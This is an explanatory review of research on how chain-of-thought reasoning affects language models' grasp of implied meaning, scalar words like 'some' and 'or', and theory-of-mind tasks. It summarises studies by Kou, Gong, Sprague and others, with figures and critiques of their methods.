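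The last task was to choose the best of four apartments, each described by 80 statements. In the human study, people saw 48 statements for four seconds each and chose better after a distraction than after deliberation. Reasoning improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choices by 10 to 14 points, depending on how close the options were, but made Llama 3.1 70B much worse, largely because it often failed to give an answer. The researchers think reasoning mostly helped because a model can look back at every statement, while a person has to rely on memory. But deliberation may not hurt people much on this task, since the human result comes from Dijksterhuis's research on "unconscious thought", which has replicated poorly.

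These explanations are reasonable, but together they make the parallel with people hard to refute, because when a model doesn't get worse, some difference between models and people can usually explain why. The researchers also acknowledge that they had to adapt the tasks for the models, and that doing so may have removed the harm.

### What thinking does on ordinary tasks

To judge whether losses like these are unusual, we can compare them with the average effect of chain of thought. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, pooled 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. On average, chain of thought added 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks, models averaged 56.8 with it and 56.1 without.

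The team then tested 14 models on 20 sets of questions and found much the same pattern. On MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, as much as 95% of the total gain from chain of thought came from cases where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. On SiQA, which asks about everyday social situations and involves little calculation, chain of thought made little or no difference. Sprague and colleagues concluded that chain of thought mainly helps a model carry out a calculation and keep track of the intermediate results.

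Outside mathematics and logic, then, these prompts usually had almost no effect, and large losses were rare. Liu and colleagues compared their 50 results with 378 comparisons from this earlier study by drawing 100,000 random samples of 50 from the 378. None of the samples had as large an average loss as theirs, and only 11 had as many losses. Choosing tasks on which deliberation hurts people seems to be a good way to find tasks on which it hurts models. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the 50 results come from only six tasks and are not independent.

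### Newer models

In experiments from 2026, thinking still harms performance on some recognition and perception tasks, but the harm is smaller and less consistent. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) compared the same weights with and without thinking on tests about individual letters. In one test, models had to judge whether a string was a palindrome (the same read backwards). With four worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B got 95.2% right without thinking and 88.6% with it. With no examples, thinking raised its score from 91.9% to 95.5%. Gemma 4 31B scored almost the same in both modes on this test and the other easy ones.

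In the four-example version, all of Qwen's extra errors with thinking were missed palindromes. It recognised 91% of the real ones without thinking and 77% with it, and almost never accepted a false one in either mode. Thinking seems to have biased it towards answering no, much as describing the robber made witnesses more likely to answer "not present". But anyone can state the rule for a palindrome and check it letter by letter, so the errors can't be explained by knowledge that is hard to put into words.

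*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compared small open reasoning models with ordinary models, mostly from the same families. The reasoning models did better on four of six benchmarks, but on LogiQA2, a set of logic puzzles in prose, the ordinary models scored higher, 58.4% to 54.1%. The ordinary models skipped necessary steps more often (in 34.2% of answers, against 20.3%) but often still answered correctly. Nyandwi and colleagues suggest that LogiQA2 rewards quick recognition of an argument's form. That may be right, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result, and logic is one of the areas where Sprague's team found that reasoning helps. The ordinary models also wrote out their reasoning, so the result is better evidence about reasoning training than about thinking itself.

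The best update to the face experiment uses questions about pictures, such as which of two overlapping shapes is in front. In *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, Zhang (2026) found that a short chain of thought lowered accuracy in six of eight open models, by 1.4 to 9.2 points. After excluding one artificial set of pictures that exaggerated the effect, Zhang found that three models lost accuracy and one gained. Meaningless filler of the same length barely lowered accuracy, so the content of the reasoning must have mattered.

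Zhang then kept a model's written reasoning, without its conclusion, and replaced the picture with one that was identical except that the other shape was in front. When models answered directly, the swap changed their answers by up to 77 points on a scale where 100 means that the answer always follows the picture. With the old reasoning in place, the swap changed them by only 2 to 9 points, because the models were answering from their own description and hardly using the picture. However, thinking did not hurt the six frontier models in the study, and three of them (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon) followed the new picture even when it contradicted what they had written.

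### From letters to tact

Liu's method starts from tasks on which deliberation makes people worse, but there is little evidence that deliberation makes people worse at social tasks. Experiments on reading feelings have had mixed results, and those on the word "some" suggest that people interpret it less literally when they have more time. All six of Liu's tasks also have a right answer, while there is no single right way to write a tactful reply. The results show that thinking can seriously harm a model's performance, but we can't infer from them that it will harm tact.

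Tone is like the grammar task in that a model picks up a style from examples and may be able to match a style it can't describe well. Suppose it reads the tired programmer's message, writes "user is casual and fatigued; express empathy, then offer options", and follows that instruction. The reply could easily sound worse than one written immediately. But this requires the description to be poor and the model to follow it at the expense of the message itself, and neither is certain. Training text includes a great deal about manners and style, as it does about logic, so the model's descriptions may be good. And a model that can disregard its own bad description of a picture may be able to do the same with a message.

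Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, reasoned that stereotypes, like grammars, come from patterns that people and models absorb without instruction, so thinking might disrupt both. They had models pair words about careers and families with men's and women's names, ran similar tests for 14 other stereotypes, and scored the pairings from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. Turning on thinking cut Claude Opus 4.1's average score from 0.59 to 0.18. It made no significant difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash's score, and neither did prompting Llama 3.3 to reason.

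Apsel and Jones then tested neutral words that usually appear near positive or negative ones, such as "cause", which often comes before words like "damage" and "illness". Thinking did not weaken these associations, as it should have if it disrupted absorbed patterns in general. More likely, thinking gave some models a chance to identify a stereotype and avoid it, as their developers had trained them to. The effect of thinking on tone may likewise depend on how developers have trained a model to handle tone, and the letter-string task doesn't draw on any comparable training.

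## Does thinking make a model take words too literally?

Thinking usually makes models take the words "some" and "or" too literally, but it leaves them about as good as before, or better, at understanding most other kinds of implied meaning. The main evidence for both claims comes from Kou and colleagues.

The philosopher H. P. Grice distinguished two kinds of implicature. A generalized implicature comes with a particular word unless the context blocks it. "Some" suggests "not all" in most conversations, and "you can have soup or salad" suggests "not both". A particularized implicature depends on the situation. "I wore gloves" means "no" only in reply to a question like "Did you leave fingerprints?" *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (2022) explains that speakers can take back either kind.

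If the effort account of human listeners applies to models, more thinking should produce more implicatures of both kinds. If the default-and-cancel account applies, more thinking should weaken the implicature of "some", but the one about gloves should stay as strong or get stronger, because a reader can reach it only by working it out.

### How the experiment worked

A typical question gave a model the sentence "Some boys play" and asked whether it would conclude that the speaker believes "Not all boys play". "Yes" was the everyday reading and "no" was the literal one. Each model answered every question three times without thinking and three times with thinking that could run up to 8,192 tokens. The researchers kept the sampling settings the same and shuffled the answer options. In the results below, a negative change means thinking made the model more literal.

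For models that always think, Kou and colleagues created a baseline by forcing the thinking block to be empty. For GPT-5 and OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, they compared the lowest effort level with the highest, so those results compare a little thinking with a lot.

Other questions covered metaphors, indirect answers, graded words ("adequate" suggests "not good") and presuppositions, which are things a sentence takes for granted. For example, "The tests failed again" presupposes that they had failed before.

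A second experiment measured how the model's answer changed as its reasoning went on. The researchers took a trace the model had already produced, kept only the first *t* tokens, closed the thinking block and made the model answer. They repeated this with larger values of *t*, up to 2,048. A model cut off in mid-sentence is answering under odd conditions, so these answers don't reveal what it really thought at each point. It is reassuring, however, that with no trace at all the method gave nearly the same result as turning thinking off.

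### Most models became more literal

In Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, thinking reduced the share of everyday readings by 28.2 percentage points for "some" and 36.4 for "or". The share fell further in the larger Qwen3-32B, by 51.3 and 46.5 points. These tests had only 26 to 33 questions per word, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain. On a larger set with 300 questions per word, Qwen3-8B's share fell by 37.7 points for both words.

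Thirty of the 40 open models counted as having become more literal because each showed a statistically significant shift on at least one of the two words and passed checks on the answer format. Of the other ten, five showed no significant change, one shifted only on yes/no questions, and four moved towards the everyday reading. Among the closed models, GPT-5 dropped by 20.6 points on "some" and 18.8 on "or".

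The table shows the change for selected models in percentage points. The first three columns use yes/no questions. A dagger marks changes too small to distinguish from zero.

| Model | "Some" | "Or" | Graded words | Indirect answers (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2 | −36.4 | +5.5 | +6.5† |
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 | −46.5 | +4.0 | +2.5† |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −16.7† | −22.2 | +15.5 | +10.5 |
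| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −50.0 | −57.6 | −32.9 | +26.0 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −18.8 | +7.5 | +6.2† |
| GPT-5.4 | +2.5† | −20.0 | +15.0 | +2.5† |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +8.9 | +1.9† | +41.7 | +10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | +10.6† | +20.8 | +2.5† |

Thinking doesn't make models more literal about everything. Most models in the table took graded words less literally when thinking, although some smaller models became more literal about these words too.

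On the larger set, Qwen3.8-27B, one of the newest models in the study, gave 13.7 points fewer everyday readings of "some" on average, but the change depended on negation. Its everyday readings fell by 59.7 points when both sentences in a question contained a negation and rose by 56.2 when only the first did. Taking "some" more literally would not by itself produce opposite results, so the way this model handles negation must also play a part.

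### The everyday reading often comes first

In the trace experiment, Qwen3-8B gave "some" its everyday reading 35.8% of the time with an empty trace. This rose to 52.0% after the first 128 tokens of reasoning and fell to 1.1% by the end of the trace. In 67.4% of traces, the model gave the everyday reading when stopped at some early point and the literal reading at the end. The study's title, *Entertain, then Cancel*, refers to this pattern.

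Capping the thinking budget gave a similar result. Compared with no thinking, a budget of 128 tokens raised Qwen3-8B's everyday readings of "some" by 37.2 points and 512 tokens raised them by only 5.1, while 1,024 tokens lowered them by 21.8. This model became less literal with a little thinking but more literal with a lot, so testing only one budget could have shown either effect.

Not every model showed the early rise. Qwen3-32B and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning showed only the later fall, with Phi-4-reasoning dropping from 61.5% to 9.0%. Qwen3.5-9B seemed to show the full pattern, but the researchers had to discard nearly two-thirds of its traces because they produced an invalid answer at one or more cuts.

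Kou and colleagues think the models use their later reasoning to check what strictly follows from the sentence. In one trace they reproduce, the model was asked whether "Some elephants are mammals" is a good way to describe the facts. It wrote that all elephants are mammals, defined "some" as "at least one" and called the sentence technically correct, though perhaps not the most precise. It had not settled on an answer when the researchers cut off its reasoning, and it then answered that the description was good.

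This explanation suggests that words like "technically" should appear just before the reading changes. The researchers predicted this in advance, but the prediction failed. Such words came before the change in only 20.6% of the Qwen3-8B traces where the reading changed, and they appeared in 39.1% of the traces where it didn't. The experiment therefore shows roughly when the everyday reading disappears, but not what causes it to disappear.

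The overall direction is the reverse of what psychologists found in people, who become more literal when rushed or distracted. Only the early rise in some models resembles the human pattern, but it may be the fairer comparison because those people had only seconds to think. Kou and colleagues also tried to distract models, with thinking off, by putting 2,048 words of unrelated text before the question. Qwen3-8B became more literal, as people do, but Qwen3-14B became less literal.

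Some models were also very literal to begin with. Most adults reject sentences like "Some elephants are mammals", but Qwen3-8B accepted 96.7% of them without thinking, so thinking could hardly make it more literal on these sentences.

### Results that point the other way

Thinking made DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 less literal. Everyday readings of "some" rose by 8.9 points in DeepSeek-V4 Pro, 16.9 in the smaller DeepSeek-V4 Flash and 21.2 in Claude Sonnet 4.6. If these results are sound, a model can think at length and still understand "some" as people normally do.

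However, the everyday answer to the questions was always yes, so a model that said yes more often would look less literal. The researchers therefore tried two other versions. One reworded the question so that the everyday answer was no. The other asked whether, if the first sentence is true, the second must be true, may be true or must be false.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's gain reversed when the question changed. Across "some", "or" and similar words, thinking lowered its everyday readings by 13.0 points with the reworded question and by 9.7 points with the three-way choice. With thinking, it also said yes more often when the researchers removed the speaker's sentence, which left nothing to interpret. Much of its apparent gain therefore came from a greater tendency to say yes. Claude Opus 4.8 became slightly less literal under both yes/no wordings and barely changed on the three-way choice. The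 researchers tested DeepSeek-V4 only on the original question, so we can't tell how much of its gain is real.

The same checks weaken some of the evidence that thinking makes models more literal. When "no" was the everyday answer, thinking made Qwen3-8B 22.7 points less literal. It moved towards "no" under both wordings, so part of its fall to 1.1% probably comes from a greater tendency to say "no". The evidence for GPT-5 is stronger. Without the speaker's sentence, extra effort made it say "yes" more often, which should have made it look less literal, but it still became more literal when the sentence was included.

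The three-way choice avoids any bias toward answering yes or no, and 21 of the 24 models that took it on the larger set became more literal about at least one of the words. But the model has to assume that one sentence is true and decide whether the other follows, which sounds like a logic exercise, and in logic "not all" doesn't follow from "some". A model that becomes more literal here may just be doing the exercise correctly. The yes/no question is closer to conversation, since it is about what the speaker believes, but it is open to yes and no biases. Each format has a serious flaw, so the case for a literal shift depends on many models moving the same way in both.

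### Meanings that depend on the situation

Thinking generally helped when a model had to use the context. In Qwen3-8B, it raised accuracy by 10.7 points on metaphors, 22.2 points on presuppositions, and 17.5 points on Circa, a set of indirect answers to yes/no questions. In one Circa item, someone considering a job change is asked whether they want a new challenge and replies that they have been bored at work. None of the 14 models tested on both Circa and a set of presuppositions from real text did significantly worse on either with thinking.

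Other studies of reasoning and presuppositions have found less favorable results. Kou and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which models with stronger reasoning judged presuppositions less like people do. In another study, reasoning raised scores by only 2 to 11 points on questions that contained a false presupposition.

Tang (2026) tested models on *BrainBench*, a collection of 100 trick questions, and also found that thinking helps with social meaning. In one group of questions, models go wrong if they take a request or a sarcastic remark literally. Thinking raised accuracy on this group by 26.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 33.3 for Claude Opus 4.6, each model's largest gain across the 20 groups. Tang suggests that extra reasoning lets a model reconsider its first, literal interpretation. Kou's team saw the opposite with "some", where the literal interpretation came last.

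These gains are large, but the group contains only five questions. Tang describes ten runs of each, but the reported totals are consistent with only three, so the gains amount to four and five extra correct answers out of 15. Another group of questions depends on the scope of a word, such as whether a number means "exactly" or "at least". On these, thinking raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 13.3 points and lowered Claude's by 20, differences of only two and three answers.

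Results from real conversation are less encouraging. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, built a test called ImplicatureX, partly from recorded telephone calls. In one call, a speaker says "We're close to the golf course", which implies that they play golf near home. The researchers compared six sizes of Qwen3 and two GPT models with and without thinking. On 50 implicatures of this kind, thinking lowered accuracy in five of the eight models and made no difference in two. It helped only the smallest Qwen3, which scored zero without it. GPT-5.4 scored 44% either way, while people scored 78%. On short invented dialogues, where the clues are usually plainer, thinking raised the scores of both GPT models and the largest Qwen3 by four to seven points.

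The wording of the question may explain part of the disagreement. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues asked whether an interpretation was true or false, which may set a stricter standard than asking what the speaker meant. Kou and colleagues planned to test this by asking about the same items both ways, but didn't run the comparison. A 512-token limit on Qwen3's thinking may also have lowered some scores. Even so, most of the reported gains come from short, tidy examples, so they may not extend to ordinary conversation.

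### Is the literal reading a mistake?

The most serious objection to treating the literal shift as harm is that both readings are permissible in these questions, as Kou and colleagues accept. Someone who hears only "Some boys play" doesn't know how many boys the speaker looked at. If the speaker looked at only three of twenty, a careful listener shouldn't conclude that the speaker believes the rest aren't playing.

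What a sentence means also depends on the earlier conversation. Cho and Kim (2024), in *Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs*, discuss the reply "Some students passed the exam". It clearly means that not all of them did if the question was "Did all students pass the exam?", but leaves this open if the question was "Did any students pass the exam?" Most of Kou's sentences came with no such context, so a model that read them literally hadn't ignored any evidence about what the speaker meant.

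The researchers did run a smaller test that supplied such evidence, using scenarios in which the speaker had checked either every object or only a few. A panel of human experts judged 24 of the scenarios and agreed on every one. If all the objects had the property, saying "some" was misleading when the speaker had checked them all, but fine when the speaker had checked only a few. A good listener should therefore infer "not all" mainly when the speaker has checked every object.

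Most models hardly distinguished the two cases, with or without thinking. The exception was gpt-oss-120b, whose rate of everyday readings was 84.0 points higher at low effort when the speaker had checked everything, but only 62.5 points higher at high effort. This is better evidence of a lost skill than a lower rate alone, because the right answer depended on something the scenario stated. But only one model showed it, and that model still made the distinction most of the time.

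ImplicatureX can also be used to test for mistakes, because people rated the same items. Its 46 examples of "some" come from telephone calls, and in every one, raters on average found "not all" the more likely reading. Thinking made six of the eight models less likely to accept that reading. GPT-5.2 fell from 37 correct answers to 31, and GPT-5.4 from 41 to 38. Kou and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen3-8B without the 512-token limit, and its accuracy fell from 100% to 65.2%.

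Thinking does seem to move models away from what people understand on this test, but the perfect score without thinking is suspicious. When Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues hid the speaker's words and showed Qwen3-8B only the interpretation, it still accepted "not all" 98% of the time. The model may have been giving the usual answer about "some" without working out what a speaker meant. If so, part of the decline comes from the model no longer giving a default answer that happened to be correct on this test.

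Thinking also helped models notice when a speaker took back an implicature. One caller says that some places "nail them for tax" and, in the test, adds "I think they all do that now". A listener should then become less confident that only some places do. Seven of the eight models did this more reliably with thinking, and the eighth was already close to perfect. Qwen3-14B improved from 31 to 45 correct out of 46. If the programmer writes "actually, it was all of them", an assistant that still assumes "not all" would be worse than one that was too literal at first.

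Neither study shows how the literal shift affects an assistant's replies. Kou and colleagues collected answers in the models' own words, but based their main conclusions on multiple-choice questions because the AI raters used to classify the free-form answers agreed too poorly with human judgements. A model might reject the inference "not all" in a multiple-choice question and still send the tired programmer a sensible message. It might also ask whether every test had failed, which would be irritating but do little damage.

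### Where the literal reading comes from

Kou and colleagues expected models to start taking words too literally during reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check, because those problems reward strict reasoning. They tested models saved at successive stages of training, with thinking off. The results did not support a single explanation.

OLMo-3's base model, which had learned only from raw text, gave "some" its everyday reading 75.6% of the time. That rate fell to 39.7% after fine-tuning on reasoning traces. It rose to 53.8% after preference tuning, which trains a model towards the better of two replies, then fell to 32.1% by the end of reinforcement learning. But when the developers applied reinforcement learning on mathematics directly to the base model, the rate was 78.2%, so learning from checkable answers was evidently not enough to make this model literal.

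Tülu-3, another openly documented model, changed at a different point. Its rate fell from 46.2% to 14.1% at preference tuning and stayed there through reinforcement learning. Imitating reasoning traces also doesn't always make a model literal. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, trained on a larger model's traces, took the everyday reading 85.9% of the time without thinking, compared with 41.0% for the comparison base model.

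These comparisons can't isolate a cause, because each stage changes both the training data and the method, and the researchers did not vary them separately. The content of the data may matter more than the type of training, since traces full of strict definitions could teach something different from traces that consider what a speaker meant. The results do show that reasoning training doesn't always make models literal. They also show that switching off thinking won't always restore the everyday reading, because training can make a model literal even before it writes any reasoning.

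### Recovering the everyday reading

If the everyday reading appears early in the trace, one remedy is to take the model's answer at that point. Kou and colleagues tried this on questions about what a speaker believes when they say a sentence with "some" or "or", using the answer the model gave after its first 128 tokens. On the questions where the literal shift was strongest, Qwen3-8B's rate of everyday readings rose from 1.2% to 20.5%. In a DeepSeek model built on the same base, the rate went up from 2.2% to 8.1%.

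The improvement is real but small, since Qwen3-8B still gave the literal answer about four times in five. The remedy is also exploratory, because the team arrived at it after two earlier rounds of experiments and tested it on only two closely related models. Accuracy on questions with a literal answer necessarily stayed the same, because the method skips them. It recognises the questions it targets by their standard wording. Programmers' messages have no such wording, so an assistant would need another way to recognise when to trust its early answer. The published comparison also omits the simplest alternative, which is to leave thinking off for the questions the method targets.

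Four other remedies failed to meet the standards for success, which the researchers had set, along with descriptions of the remedies, before running the tests. The remedies were putting a sentence about the speaker's intention at the start of the trace, adding a check before the thinking ended, fine-tuning models on their own correct traces, and using those traces for preference tuning.

In Qwen3-8B, the opening sentence raised the rate of the everyday reading of "some" from 0% to 12.8%, while a neutral sentence of the same length raised it to only 2.6%. Without thinking, the rate was 29.5%. In the newer Qwen3.5-9B, the opening sentence raised the rate from 1.3% to 44.9%, slightly above the 39.7% without thinking. So the shift toward literal readings seems to depend partly on what the model starts thinking about, as well as on how long it thinks.

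Experiments with prompts support this. Grice argued that listeners assume speakers are trying to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear. When a remark seems to break one of these maxims, listeners look for another meaning that makes sense. *Is the Pope Catholic?* (2023) describes an early attempt to put this reasoning into a prompt. On indirect answers, an older OpenAI model scored 71% when given worked examples and 87% when it also reasoned through Grice's maxims.

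Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, tested whether a general summary of Grice's theory would help models understand implied meanings without worked examples. They gave six models 520 questions about irony, metaphor, indirect requests, polite deceptions and remarks that break Grice's maxims. Some prompts asked only for an answer, some asked the model to think step by step, and some summarised the theory and told the model to reason with it.

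Four of the six models scored lower with ordinary step-by-step thinking than with direct answers, though usually by very little. All six scored higher with the prompt that included Grice's theory than with either of these. GPT-4o scored 84.2% with direct answers, 87.7% with step-by-step thinking and 94.0% with the theory, which was higher than the human average. Telling models to reason with an irrelevant theory, such as graph theory, usually lowered their scores compared with a plain step-by-step prompt, so mentioning a theory was not enough by itself to produce the gain.

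Training can use the same idea. *Understand the Implication* (2025) introduces about 66,200 examples of implied meaning, each with a written explanation of why one reading is right and another wrong. Models trained on these explanations got better at working out what speakers imply.

It's unclear whether Sato's prompts would help with "some", because none of the questions tested it and the models date from before thinking modes were common. The questions also favoured the theory, because Sato and colleagues chose the kinds that involve non-literal meaning. A prompt that made a model search every remark for a hidden message would have done well on them. Testing whether the models had become better at reading intent would also require remarks that are meant literally. An assistant that took "can we ship tonight?" as a complaint about the programmer's speed would have misread the manager as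 badly as one that took every "some" literally.

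## Does thinking help a model work out what people believe, feel and want?

Thinking sometimes helps, depending on what the model has to infer. It tends to make models read "some" and "or" too literally, but theory of mind often requires a different kind of reasoning. To know what a colleague believes about tonight's release, for example, a model may have to work out which test results the colleague has seen, and it can use a chain of thought to keep track of them. In recent multiple-choice tests, thinking mostly helped larger models infer unstated feelings, but it tended to lower accuracy on intentions. The results for beliefs conflict, and some of the worst may be due to a limit on how much the models could write.

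### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models three theory-of-mind tests. ToMBench uses short stories about everyday situations. ToMATO uses conversations between role-playing language models. In one conversation, Liam presses his friend Ethan to admit that something is wrong, and the model being tested has to say how Liam feels as he does so. HiToM tests nested beliefs, meaning beliefs about what somebody else believes.

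One HiToM story starts with five people in a bathroom and a pepper in a suitcase. Sophia moves the pepper to a bottle and leaves. Lily later moves it to a pantry and leaves, and Alexander, the last person there, puts it back in the suitcase. The easiest question is where the pepper really is. A first-order question might be where Sophia thinks it is. The answer is the bottle, because she left before the later moves. A second-order question might be where Alexander thinks Sophia thinks it is. The answer is again the bottle, because he watched her put it there and leave. Fourth-order questions take the form "Where does Alexander think Lucas thinks Lily thinks Sophia thinks the pepper is?"

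Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B each appear twice among the nine models, once with thinking on and once with it off. These are the study's only comparisons that use the same weights. The other pairs, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3, also differ in training.

| Test | GPT-4o → o3 | DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | Qwen3-8B (off → on) | Qwen3-32B (off → on) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMBench | 79.7% → 81.8% | 76.3% → 80.1% | 67.4% → 72.9% | 75.4% → 77.5% |
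| ToMATO | 82.2% → 81.7% | 78.2% → 74.9% | 70.5% → 64.8% | 73.2% → 71.4% |
| HiToM | 60.7% → 74.7% | 69.4% → 54.9% | 55.8% → 48.1% | 58.6% → 68.0% |

In every pair, the reasoning model scored higher than its non-reasoning counterpart on ToMBench and lower on ToMATO, though GPT-4o's lead over o3 on ToMATO was only half a point. Results on HiToM were mixed. DeepSeek-R1 answered 98.8% of the easiest questions correctly but only 19.6% of the fourth-order ones, compared with 60.8% for DeepSeek-V3. Thinking also lowered Qwen3-8B's scores on second-order questions and above, but it raised Qwen3-32B's scores at every level, including the fourth (from 40.4% to 44.6%).

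More thinking appeared to reduce accuracy on HiToM. R1's wrong answers were mostly very long, and o3's accuracy fell from 83.8% at its lowest effort level to 69.3% at its highest. On ToMATO and ToMBench, the effort level made almost no difference.

Qwen3-8B did much better on HiToM with moderate thinking than with thinking off or with its usual thinking. It scored 70.6% when Gong and colleagues stopped its thinking after 1,500 tokens and made it answer. With thinking off, asking models to reason step by step also helped on this test, raising Qwen3-32B's score from 52.5% to 64.7%. However, the lower figure is six points below the same model's score in the main comparison, so the set-up evidently matters too.

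Removing the answer options had a similar effect. HiToM questions can offer 15 containers to choose from, and in their traces, models searched for reasons to pick one instead of following the story. Without the options, R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1%, and Qwen3-8B's score with thinking rose from 48.1% to 62.9%. With thinking off, removing the options lowered Qwen3-8B's score by almost five points.

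Gong and colleagues turned these observations into two methods. The first, Slow-to-Fast, counts how often a reasoning model writes "wait", which such models often do before they recheck something or change approach. It replaces the third "wait" with an instruction to answer by intuition. On HiToM, this raised the score from 57.1% to 70.1% for one model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces, and from 48.1% to 55.7% for Qwen3-8B. It also raised Qwen3-8B's score on ToMATO from 64.8% to 70.0%. But with thinking off, Qwen3-8B had scored 55.8% on HiToM and 70.5% on ToMATO, so Slow-to-Fast only returned it to about those scores.

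The second method, Think-to-Match, adds a step that hides the options while the model thinks, then shows them and asks for a choice. It improved scores on HiToM, where a careful reader can deduce the answer without seeing the options, but not on the other two tests, whose questions are more open. For example, one ToMBench question asks why a child smiles at another on a playground. A model that couldn't see the options decided that the smile might be a signal about going to the park, which was not one of the four answers.

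Gong and colleagues attribute the harm to the fact that reasoning about minds, unlike mathematics, has few intermediate steps that a model can check. Long reasoning therefore adds noise and may replace a correct first answer. This explanation seems to fit their own results poorly. HiToM is the most mathematical of the three tests, because its answers follow from who was in the room and when. Thinking helped on ToMBench, which leaves much more to interpretation.

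### The length limit

A limit on output length may be a simpler explanation for the HiToM results. Gong and colleagues limited each model's output to 2,048 tokens wherever the model allowed it. That is roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters, since English text averages a little over four characters per token. R1's errors on HiToM form a large peak at that length. A model that is cut off mid-reasoning gives no answer, and a missing answer would normally count as wrong.

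Such unfinished answers would explain much of the pattern. The hardest questions produce the longest reasoning, so they would reach the output limit most often, while ToMBench questions would rarely reach it. All the remedies that worked would also have prevented unfinished answers, because they shorten the reasoning or make the model answer before it reaches the limit. For Qwen3-32B on HiToM, the best thinking limit was 2,000 tokens. If the model's ordinary output stopped at 2,048 tokens, both conditions allowed almost the same amount of thinking, and the main difference was that the thinking limit forced the model to answer.

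The decline in o3 could have the same cause. OpenAI counts a model's hidden reasoning towards its output limit, so o3 at high effort could have reached that limit before it wrote anything visible.

Neither the main text nor the appendix gives the number of unfinished answers, so we can't tell how much of the collapse they account for. The study's descriptions of the token limit also conflict. The general settings apply the limit to every model that allows one, but a later comparison describes the same baseline scores as produced without a limit. If the later description is right, the limit can't explain the collapse.

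Unfinished answers probably don't explain all of the losses. Gong and colleagues read wrong answers and found mistakes in the reasoning. Some models updated a character's belief after that character had left the room, and others took a character's claim about an object as proof of where it was. Thinking also lowered scores on ToMATO, where R1's errors were fewer and less concentrated at one length. The safest reading is that thinking slightly hurt these models on conversations. The large losses on nested beliefs need a rerun with a much higher limit.

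Other data on effort levels don't show a general collapse. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, reproduce scores that Kim and colleagues published in 2025 for two other OpenAI models. On reworded stories about moved objects, o1 improved from 67.8% at low effort to 73.0% at high. The smaller o3-mini scored 64.0% at both.

That score stayed the same because a gain on some stories offset a loss on others. In some, a character missed the move and has a false belief about where the object is, while in others the character has a true belief. As effort increased, o3-mini's accuracy on false beliefs rose from 62.5% to 99.5%, while its accuracy on true beliefs fell from 65.5% to 28.5%. With more thinking, it seems to have assumed that the character was mistaken. An assistant with this habit would do well with the colleague who missed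 last night's test results, but might explain those results to someone who had already read them.

In *Mind Your Theory*, Wagner, Alon and colleagues divide theory of mind into two steps. The first is deciding whether, and how deeply, to consider someone's mental state, and the second is inferring that state correctly. Most tests examine only the second step. A model that finds a hidden misunderstanding in every story has gone wrong at the first. More thinking doesn't always cause this error, though, because o1 got better at questions about true beliefs as its reasoning effort increased.

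### Familiar stories with a twist

Models may pass theory-of-mind tests because their training data contains the same stories, so researchers often change a detail to see if the model accounts for the change. De Haan and colleagues did this with Claude, with thinking on and off, and compared it with three other reasoning models.

On the classic stories, thinking made little difference because Claude was already almost perfect without it. On 14 altered questions, it earned 10 points with thinking and 7 without. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels it "nike shoes" himself, and then reads the label. Claude without thinking answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes, but corrected itself when the researchers asked why. The researchers conclude that thinking makes models more reliable at using the understanding of minds they already have, rather than giving them a new one.

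The Jake example supports this, since Claude reached the right answer as soon as it had a second chance. But the researchers gave partial credit for corrections like this one, which makes the score harder to interpret, because a model that got no second chance would have scored lower. With only 14 questions, a few different answers would also change the overall result.

Thinking didn't help with every altered story. In one, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and while he is away Lin moves it to a suitcase. The flower is meant to be in plain view on the suitcase, so Adu should see it when he returns. Claude called this "a classic false belief task" in its trace and answered that Adu would look on the chest. With or without thinking, it scored zero on all four questions involving transparent containers or objects in plain view. De Haan and colleagues suggest that a reader has to picture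 the scene to get these right. The trace also suggests that Claude treated the story as a familiar puzzle and ignored its details.

Tests in which a model has to act on its beliefs about others also favour thinking. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026), models could share information with other players, stay silent, or give up half a point to lie. Models that think did better overall, and their advantage was largest when the right move was to say nothing. They also lied more effectively, giving up the half point to deceive an opponent who knew the truth but not when the opponent was already wrong. Extra description in the stories could still confuse them. The comparison was between different models, so thinking may not be the only reason for the gap.

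### Feelings that nobody states

Working out how somebody feels is harder to reduce to rules, and people often disagree about the answer. *PERSO* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real arguments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. A model read a post and one reply, then predicted what the original poster would believe, feel and intend in their next message, choosing from four options each time.

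Thinking raised accuracy on emotions in the two larger Qwen-3.5 models, from 35.75% to 41.25% in the 35B version and from 41.0% to 48.75% in the 397B version. The 4B model scored about 25%, the same as guessing, with or without thinking. Belief scores fell in all three sizes, by 1.5 to 2.5 points. The test has 400 questions of each kind, so with thinking the largest model got 31 more emotion questions right and six fewer belief questions. A loss of six could easily be chance, although all three models moved the same way.

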